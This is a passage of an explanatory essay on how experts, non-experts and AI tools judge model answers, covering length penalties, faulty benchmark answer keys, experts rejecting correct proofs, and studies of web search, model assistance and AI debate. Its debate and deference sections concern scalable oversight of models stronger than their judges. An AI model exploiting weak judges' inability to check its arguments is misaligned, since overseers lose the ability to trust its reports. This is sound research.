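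An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points out of 100, and one of 1,000 characters gains 2.9. Extra text lowers the score unless it earns at least 1% of the available points for every 340 characters, or roughly 55 words. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the length adjustment applies to each grade before averaging, and only the final average has to stay within the reporting range. A long, poor answer can therefore score below zero and lower the average.

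The length penalty is large enough to affect comparisons between models. On this test, answers from KMed-31B, a medical model, averaged about 4,400 characters, while those from GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 3,100. The penalty lowered KMed-31B's score by about 7 points and GPT-5.6-sol's by about 3.

*MDIA* (2026), a paper by TietAI employees about their own medical system, shows the effect of the length rule. The developers told the system to cut wordiness but keep every drug dose and warning sign. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the adjusted score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The length penalty fell by about 4.7 points, so the score before the adjustment must have fallen by about 3.6. The shorter answers had lost some content that the rubric rewards, but the smaller penalty more than made up for it. The one-point rise is smaller than the uncertainty in the score, which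 the developers put at 2.3 points.

The rule reduces the benefit of padding, but it penalizes a necessary warning as much as a needless introduction. It also doesn't address layout, which OpenEvidence raised in its complaint, relayed by Kucharski, about the missing email header. A header may be a fair requirement if someone asked for an email. But physicians wrote the criteria, so if the complaint is right, the experts made surface features part of the standard.

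### Where protection should fail

An expert's advantage depends on noticing that something is wrong or missing, so it should shrink outside the expert's own topic. A cardiologist reading about a rare skin disease may have no expected answer to compare with the text, and may instead judge it by its confident tone or long list of references. The study of research claims offers a little support for this. Scientists from other fields and people with other graduate training did not differ significantly from laypeople in how widely they thought the generics applied. However, each of those groups had only about 20 people, and the scientists from other fields did react more strongly than laypeople to the past tense.

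Time pressure should also weaken this protection. Knowledge makes checking quicker, but looking up a dose or reading a case still takes minutes, while anyone can see at a glance that an answer is long and well organised. The law professors and the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study mostly spent too little time on each comparison for such checks. Wu and Aji's experts, who took about two minutes per comparison, caught major errors far better than the crowdworkers did, but those errors could be spotted without looking anything up. None of these studies varied the time allowed, so the prediction is untested.

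Expertise should help least when every answer is correct. If two answers give the right diagnosis and the right treatment, even a specialist can choose only by completeness, clarity or taste. As models make fewer mistakes, more comparisons will be like this, and experts' preferences will be weaker evidence of correctness. On MedArena, only about a fifth of the clinicians who explained their choice cited accuracy, while about a third cited depth and detail. A forced choice makes this worse, because a grader who sees no difference in substance has to find some other reason to pick a winner.

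Projects can reduce the influence of surface cues by asking judges whether each answer is correct before asking which they prefer, and by allowing ties. They can also remove cues before grading, as SciArena does by converting every answer to plain text. Length is harder to control, because cutting answers to a fixed size may remove the sentence an expert would look for.

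## Correct but unconventional answers that experts reject

A specialist who ignores length and layout can still reject a correct answer. The answer key may be wrong or too narrow, the answer may contradict what most people in the field believe, or the grader may treat their own difficulty following an unfamiliar method as a flaw in the answer. As models improve, these mistakes will make up a larger share of experts' rejections.

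### Who is right when expert and model disagree

An expert might grade a model on yes-or-no questions by working out each answer and marking the model wrong whenever the two differ. Suppose the expert is right 65% of the time, as GPQA's experts were on four-option questions, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, because only two answers are possible.

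model right, expert wrong: 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315
expert right, model wrong: 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065

They disagree on 38% of the questions, and the model is right in 0.315 / 0.38, or 83%, of those disagreements. If the model is right only 50% of the time, the two figures become 0.175 and 0.325, and the model is right in just 35% of disagreements. With m for the model's accuracy and e for the expert's, the general formula is

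share of disagreements in which the model is right = m(1 − e) / (m(1 − e) + e(1 − m))

| Model's accuracy | Model right, expert wrong (per 1,000 questions) | Expert right, model wrong (per 1,000 questions) | Model right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | 325 | 35% |
| 65% | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 80% | 280 | 130 | 68% |
| 90% | 315 | 65 | 83% |

The expert rejects more correct answers than wrong ones when the model is more accurate than the expert. In every row, the expert rejects 35% of the model's correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones, but a stronger model gives more correct answers to reject. If a hospital always used the expert's answer when the two disagreed, accuracy would rise from 50% to 65% with the weakest model and fall from 90% to 65% with the strongest.

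The tipping point doesn't depend on errors being independent, because the share of questions that only the model gets right minus the share that only the expert gets right always equals m − e. If the expert and the strong model tend to fail on the same hard questions, the model is right in an even larger share of their disagreements. For example, if both were wrong on 8% of questions instead of 3.5%, that share would rise from 83% to 93%.

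The calculation assumes that the expert's only reason for rejecting the answer is having reached a different one. An expert who can point to a specific mistake, such as a misread lab value, has much better grounds for rejecting an answer. The accuracies also have to be for the kind of question being asked, because a model that is right 90% of the time overall may do far worse on children's drug doses.

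### Marking against a faulty key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to test AI models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues kept a question only if the leading models of the time had failed it. This filter removed questions that were too easy, but it also let through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered one of those correctly was marked wrong.

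Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models can answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. A filter that removes questions the models answer correctly leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. If the models could answer 90% of the sound questions, the share would be about a third.

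Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a team of experts and its own software. It estimated that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the recorded answers, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. Phan and colleagues later reviewed a health-focused subset and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% by a stricter count.

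None of these figures is exactly the share of wrong answer keys. A key can contradict a published paper because the paper is wrong, so an auditor who trusts the literature could reject a correct key, just as a grader might reject a correct answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, a larger audit from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its recorded answer and its written solution. Several AI models also attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to the others, which produced 1,143 corrected questions, some with changes only to the written solution. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for reasons such as experts still disagreeing or the team lacking the necessary knowledge.

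In biology and medicine, more than 92% of the questions that failed the first check were worded soundly, but 38% had an invalid recorded answer. In chemistry, 73% of the question statements and 67% of the answers were valid.

One faulty answer key concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose words that a "target" model accepts or rejects. The question asked how often the target would accept the proposals if the same model played both parts. The recorded answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the definition of the method. A grader using the old key would have failed the textbook answer. But an engineer who has seen these small differences could defend the old key, so the question should probably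 have specified theory or practice.

The corrections changed models' scores considerably. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or recorded answer changed.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
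| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The order of the models on the whole test stayed the same, so the faulty questions mainly made every model look weaker. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Some of the gain must come from clearer wording rather than from correcting false rejections. The repairers could also see models' answers when they wrote the new keys, which may have biased some keys towards typical model answers.

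Strong models can also help find wrong answer keys with little rechecking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school statistics exam. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on images or on other questions. This method can't find a wrong key that matches the models' answers.

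### Judging by what the field believes

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, and mathematicians once thought that nobody could do fundamentally better. Scientific American describes how Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, disproved this in 1960. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method needs only three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 gives 10, the sum of the two products he skipped. The method saves more steps as the numbers get longer.

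In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that an algorithm could multiply two n-digit integers in about n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven published such an algorithm in 2021, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Most specialists believed that n log n was the best possible, although nobody had proved it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated integer multiplication algorithm that needs only about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182. The exponent of log n is 0.999…, with more than 50 nines. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the bound "utterly ridiculous". Harvey added that most of OpenAI's other startling results had at least been expected to be true, but this one had not. If an exam in September 2026 had asked whether any algorithm could beat n log n, a specialist marking by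 the field's consensus would probably have marked the correct answer wrong.

Harvey, however, judged the claim plausible after two weeks of study. The new algorithm builds on Harvey's own, which few other people understand in detail. By 25 October, outside contributors had verified the result in Lean and increased ε to 2^−14.38, as Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026).

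Gasarch, a theoretical computer scientist, admits to judging such bounds partly by how they look. A tidy bound like n log n seems final to him, while one with an exponent like 2.371177 seems likely to be improved. Until October, 2.371177 was the best known exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the school method. OpenAI then lowered it to 2.25. Gasarch thought this "pretty" enough to be optimal, and in November OpenAI proved that it was. His instinct was right about matrices, although n log n had looked just as final.

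Many specialists had expected the matrix exponent to be exactly 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this and says they had no strong argument for it. Within two months, the field turned out to have been too pessimistic about multiplying numbers and too optimistic about multiplying matrices, and both beliefs rested on expectation rather than proof. Before rejecting a surprising answer, a grader can ask whether it contradicts a proof or a measurement, or only what people expected.

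Specialists' expectations are still useful evidence. OpenAI's October release also included a proof that randomness does not let computers with very little memory solve more problems, which, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), nobody had seriously doubted. Another result in the release concerned which quantum operations a computer can carry out efficiently with the right lookup table, and it was the opposite of what most specialists had expected.

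### Failing to follow the method

An expert may believe a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. The Unique Games Conjecture is about simple systems of equations in which some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture is that finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists. OpenAI's proof came with Lean code, but the accompanying paper baffled specialists.

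Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes messages in which she complained that the paper cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why they applied. She described the central construction as "alien craziness" and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. She then spent weeks studying it with GPT-6 Astra and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that in early November she gave a three-hour lecture on how the construction gets past the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts, but did not have time to cover the analysis of why it works.

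Few graders have weeks to spend on one answer. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study took about two minutes per comparison. A mathematician working at that pace would have had to judge the Unique Games paper on a first impression.

Harvey gave up on reading the multiplication paper and asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain it. After two weeks of questions, Harvey had gotten through only a small fraction of the paper, whereas the model could answer detailed questions about all of it within minutes. Harvey suggests that the writing may be clear enough for a language model and that the difficulty lies with human readers.

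Experts faced the same problem before AI wrote proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow describes giving up on fully understanding several famous proofs, even after hearing their authors explain them, and relying on colleagues who had presumably read them. A grader who has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" can't suspend judgment as Fortnow could. Adding a "cannot tell" option, similar to the MedQADE physicians' option to abstain, would keep such answers from being counted as failures.

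### Physicians who had a model's advice

Trials in which physicians can consult a model show how much of its good advice they use. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 residents, to work on written cases with or without a language model. Both groups could use their usual reference sources, and each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their choice of next steps.

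*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a later review, reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model therefore missed most of the gain they could have had by copying its answers.

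The participants may have rejected correct suggestions from the model, but the scores can't show that. They may also have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did, or not had time to ask more. Part of the model's lead may come from its thoroughness, since the graders gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

Later studies have found larger benefits in some settings:

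- *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 physicians to decide how to treat patients in five written cases, with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored roughly six points higher. These questions had no single right answer, so physicians could perhaps add the model's ideas to their own plan without having to abandon a diagnosis.
- *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different forms of advice in radiology. A standard answer from the model raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, neither of them significant. The format of the advice had a large effect, so whether physicians benefit may depend on more than whether the model is right.
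- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* had 28 physicians diagnose five cases, first alone and then after seeing the model's suggestions. Scores rose significantly. The blood specialists had done better than the other physicians at first, but that difference was no longer significant afterwards. There were only seven physicians at each level of experience, and a second look at the cases may have helped too.

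These studies used older models, and the physicians were solving cases, not grading answers. But deciding whether to accept a model's suggestion takes much the same judgment as grading it, and Goh and colleagues' trial shows that physicians can fail to use good suggestions.

### Why experts should stay sceptical

Most odd-looking answers from weaker systems are wrong. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, answered correctly 52.1% of the time. Expert physicians did 15.8% better, and residents only 0.6% better. If the 15.8% means percentage points, and if the cases had been yes-or-no questions on which models and experts erred independently, a model would have been right in only about a third of its disagreements with an expert. These models are old, but people still use cheap, small models with modest accuracy.

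*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model behind the October proofs solved only 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI gave it. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for new mathematics.

Fortnow assumes every new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise. Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it. The two positions are compatible because Aaronson's applies only to companies that have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean proofs. In 2019, before those companies had such a record, Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that turned out to be fallacious.

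An expert who accepts an answer without being able to follow it is relying on the model's reputation instead of checking the answer. With the model that is right 90% of the time, an expert who always deferred would also be right 90% of the time, but would accept all 100 wrong answers in every 1,000, including the 65 that the expert knew enough to catch. In training, those false acceptances would also reward the model for wrong arguments that experts can't follow.

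### Ways to settle a disagreement

A grader can ask for steps or sources to check instead of asking whether an answer sounds right. Lean settled the multiplication result within three weeks, while human experts were still working through the paper. Volunteers have also made some of the other proofs easier to check. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an elementary proof that the matrix exponent is at most 2.25, in about 3,600 lines of Lean. OpenAI's version has about 20,700 lines, although these include general-purpose code. Maier notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked OpenAI's formal proof about the Fourier transform.

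A clearer explanation can help as well. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite the Unique Games paper and got a better-written version, according to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). But a fluent explanation can persuade a reader without being correct. Specialists wrote solutions to justify the recorded answers in Humanity's Last Exam, yet among the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, more of these solutions were invalid than valid.

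In medicine and law, a computer usually can't check an argument, but an answer can name the trial, dose or statute it depends on so that the expert can look it up. This works less well for conclusions that rest on judgment, such as whether a frail patient would tolerate surgery.

**A second blind expert.** Another expert can grade the answer without seeing the first verdict or knowing who wrote the answer. On the same yes-or-no questions, with experts who are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors, the chance that the model is right falls with each expert who rejects its answer:

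| Experts who all reject the answer | Model right 90% of the time overall | Model right 50% of the time overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 22% |
| 3 | 58% | 14% |
| 4 | 43% | 8% |

If experts' errors were independent, four experts would all have to reject an answer before the stronger model was more likely wrong than right. In practice, experts in the same field share training and beliefs, so their errors are not independent and each additional rejection counts for less. A second expert is good at catching one person's mistake or personal preference, but a whole panel of specialists might have rejected a sub-n log n algorithm in September. Someone from a neighbouring field or a rival school of thought is more likely to add an independent opinion.

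Some answers can be checked by testing the result. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis, and running a program can show whether it gives the right output. Such a test doesn't depend on whether the expert finds the answer believable or understands how the model reached it. It also gives the expert feedback on their own judgment.

However, tests are often slow or unavailable, and they may not cover the point in dispute. Running the new multiplication algorithm could confirm that its products are correct, but the speed gain from an ε of 2^−182 would be far too small to measure on any number a computer could store. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, which people can sometimes check directly. The others were general claims that no finite number of examples could prove.

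A good test, where one exists, is the best remedy for all three causes of false rejection. Without one, a checkable argument is usually better than a second opinion when the answer contradicts what most of the field believes. A second expert is more useful when the first objected on a matter of judgment or could not follow a method that others in the field know well.

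## Non-experts with web search and AI tools

Non-experts can use the same web and AI models as experts to look up the trial, dose or statute an answer depends on, so time and good tools might make up for some of their missing training. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking non-experts to answer hard questions. They have less often asked non-experts to judge a model's answer, which is closer to a grader's job.

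### How GPQA established search resistance

A search-resistant question is one that a capable non-expert cannot answer even with unrestricted web access. GPQA tested its science questions for this by giving them to PhD candidates from other fields, who knew how to research a topic. GPQA reports that these non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly, spending more than 30 minutes on each on average. Experts answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding mistakes they acknowledged.

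Each question has four options, so a person who knows nothing will still score about 25%. The usual correction assumes that people either know an answer or pick an option at random. If someone knows a share k of the answers, their score s is

s = k + (1 − k) × 0.25, so k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

| Group | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the web | 34% | 12% |
| Experts | 65% | 53% |
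| Experts, discounting acknowledged slips | 74% | 65% |

The experts' raw score was about twice the non-experts', and after the correction for guessing it was more than four times as high, at 53% against 12%. This comparison is fairer than one between 74% and 34%, because the 74% leaves out the experts' slips while the 34% still includes the non-experts'. The correction is rough. Someone who rules out two options on each question and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average, which the formula counts as knowing a third of the answers.

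These results date from before people could ask a strong model. Anyone who pastes a GPQA question into a leading model today will probably get the right answer, so the 34% applies only to people using a search engine without today's AI tools.

### Why the Diamond subset can't measure the gap

Developers usually test models on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that the experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the 65% expert score and 34% non-expert score for this subset, but both come from the full set. The experts whose answers were used to select the Diamond questions scored 100% on them by definition.

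Selecting questions this way produces a gap in scores even when the groups are equally skilled. Suppose two "experts" and three "non-experts" all answer 448 questions by guessing. On average, both experts will be right on 28 questions, and at most one non-expert will be right on about 24 of those. On those 24, the experts score 100% and the non-experts about 17%.

The same rule would also exaggerate a real gap. If three non-experts each had a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, keeping only the questions that most of them got wrong would cut their score to 20%. New experts and new non-experts could take the 198-question Diamond test and get unbiased scores on those questions. But the gap would still be larger than on typical specialist questions, because the creators chose the questions for the difference between the two groups.

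The rule helps find hard questions with reliable answer keys, though some doubtful questions got through. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts, most of them with PhDs in relevant fields, checked and rewrote solutions to Diamond questions. They disagreed with the question writers often enough that the researchers marked seven questions as unreliable. For several of these, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt.

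### Why searching fails

Suppose the question is why a man who takes a cholesterol drug has sore thighs and dark urine a week after treatment for a chest infection. A pharmacist would suspect that the antibiotic had blocked the enzyme that clears some statins, causing the drug to build up and damage his muscles. A non-expert would probably search for the symptoms and read about exercise and dehydration. The question doesn't contain the search terms that lead to the answer, such as the name of the enzyme or the medical word for muscle breakdown.

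Specialists can also miss the paper or concept needed to check an answer. Phan and colleagues report that reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam sometimes needed a decades-old paper or a basic concept that other reviewers had not thought of to confirm an answer. In the superconductivity study, some relevant experiments were in papers that did not contain the phrase used in the question.

Even when a reader finds the right pages, the pages may contradict each other. One website says the two drugs are safe together, a leaflet warns against the combination, and a hospital guideline allows it at a low dose. A pharmacist knows which advice applies to which statin. A non-expert can choose by date or reputation, which often works, but a new paper can be weaker than an old one, and a respected source can be out of date. The superconductivity specialists caught an answer that cited a real paper whose conclusion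 later work had revised.

Finally, the reader has to join the steps, and each added step makes an error more likely. If an answer takes four steps, someone who gets each right 95% of the time will get all four right 81% of the time. At 70% per step, that falls to 24%. The pages the reader consulted may all be accurate, so the reader can't tell from them which step went wrong.

Search works much better when the question contains the words to look up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people which of two sentences correctly translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. The sentences differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Someone who knew no Lojban could look up both words in a dictionary and see that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream".

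### Novices with the web and with models

In 2026, researchers from the data company Scale AI and the research organisation SecureBio compared people who had only the web with people who also had AI models. For Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten novices answered difficult biology questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, psychology or communications. Each alternated between working without models and working with several leading ones from mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the virology test, the results were:

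| Who answered | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the web | 5.1% | up to 90 minutes |
| Experts with the web | 22.2% | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Novices with models | 27.7% | up to 90 minutes |

All the scores are low because an answer counted as correct only if the person picked out every true statement in a list. Random guessing would rarely succeed, so the scores need little correction for it.

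The web-only novices scored less than a quarter as high as the experts despite having at least three times as long. More time would probably not have helped them. Participants recorded their best guesses at intervals, and the web-only novices' scores hardly changed, while the scores of novices with models rose on most of the tests.

The novices with models beat the experts, but the experts had less time and could not use models. The study shows that a strong model can be worth more than a specialist's training on this kind of question. It did not test experts with models, so training may still help someone who has one.

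Across all of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%. The novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the models' answers. Checking can lower accuracy when the checker can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. About 83% of the participants who had models tried to verify the answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher.

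Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The study used only 18 of its questions, so 27.8% amounts to five correct answers. Questions that are hard to answer by searching can also become easy to look up once someone publishes them with their answers. A few participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

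Novices in both conditions were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 35% of the time with the web and 45% with models. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, since their overall scores were much lower. But a project that skipped expert review whenever a novice felt certain would accept more wrong answers than right ones.

### Choosing among a model's suggestions

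Getting an answer from a model involves judging which of its suggestions to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's knowledge gets through to its users. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

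| Stage | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer, after using a model | under 34.5% |

The first loss came mostly from people giving the model incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out some important details. Only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later.

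The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, the accuracy expected from picking among them at random. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that model users had. People did worse with a model that could answer nearly every question correctly than with a search engine. The models are old, and newer ones may reduce the first loss by asking better questions. A better model could also reduce the second loss by suggesting fewer wrong conditions, but that wouldn't make its users better judges.

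### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested judging more directly. They gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, subjects few of them were likely to know. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%. They then did about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools, and gave a final probability for each option.

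The non-experts ended with the correct answer 74% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer without doing any research. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer, and this half scored 73%. Experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Research also made the participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

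A careful judge will sometimes have good reason to become more confident in a wrong answer, but should become less confident on average. Suppose a wrong answer makes five claims, one of them false, and the judge checks three at random. All three will be true 40% of the time. If the judge started out 75% sure that the answer was right, three successful checks should raise that to about 88%. In the other 60% of cases, the judge finds the false claim and rejects the answer. Averaged over all wrong answers, the judge's confidence should fall from 75% to about 35%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they were missing the false claims or failing to see that those claims mattered.

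Another ten people answered the same questions using web search alone, without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw those answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The average is uncertain with ten people, but the spread suggests that search skill varies widely among people without relevant training.

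A 2022 experiment was more encouraging, because people who consulted a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people did worse on the factual questions after longer conversations with the model. This is consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and there are fewer of those things with each new model.

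### Two models arguing before lay judges

If non-experts can't find the flaw in an answer, another model might point it out. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This should help the person choose correctly if false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

Recchia and colleagues found a hint of this in a separate experiment with 192 crowdworkers, who questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. That difference could be due to chance, but the people who had read both sides did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong. Both groups scored below the model, which got 75%.

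In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 members of the public to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false, for example whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side. The models could cite reference sources in both.

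| | Before | After debate | Before | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Most of its ten-point lead over the single adviser came from judges with mainstream views, whom the adviser made less accurate. Among the sceptical judges, the 4.7-point difference between debate and the adviser could be due to chance.

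The single adviser was a weak baseline for debate because the researchers assigned it the wrong side half the time. Someone who always believed it would have scored 50%, whereas someone who always believed GPT-4 in Recchia and colleagues' study would have scored 75%. The result shows that debate protects people from an adviser that is often wrong, but not whether debate would beat simply trusting a model that is usually right.

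However, a persuasive adviser can mislead judges. Judges who started with the correct answer gave it up in about half of the 140 sessions in which the adviser argued against it.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, but still not reliable. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Always answering "50% sure" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after hearing one adviser.

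All of these judges were laypeople, so the study can't show how close debate brought them to the level of experts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used models as judges and found that debate helped in three of five pairings. These were the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.

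### Showing evidence without a verdict

A tool can also show people evidence and let them make the judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of such a tool at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers, screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Working alone with web search, they were right 75.1% of the time, while a model that searched the web and rated the same sentences was right 87.7% of the time.

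The model's rating came with a confidence level, and when that was low, people did better than the model. The researchers therefore gave the crowdworkers 611 of the 1,918 sentences, those on which the model's confidence was 75% or lower, and tried showing them different parts of its work. These are the results for the 280 sentences on which the model was least sure:

- Search results alone made no difference, and people may have ignored them.
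- Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had rated correctly. On those it had rated wrongly, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.
- The model's reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the model was right, but made people significantly worse when it was wrong.

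Only the quotations improved accuracy overall. Much of a non-expert's difficulty is in finding a passage and picking out the relevant lines, and people who are given the lines can often tell whether they support the sentence. When people also saw a verdict with the model's reasoning or confidence, they tended to follow the verdict.

Letting the model rate the sentences it was sure about and people rate the rest, with quotations to help and several people's votes combined, gave an accuracy of 91.3%, higher than either the model or the people achieved separately. In a later round, practice had raised the same pool of workers' unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the model's verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. A project that tests a tool on new raters may need to test it again after a few weeks.

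These sentences came from ordinary chatbot answers, most of which a web search can probably confirm or refute. The method may help less with questions that are hard to answer by searching, where the reader has to interpret the quotation as well as read it.

### When the verdict is only the tool's

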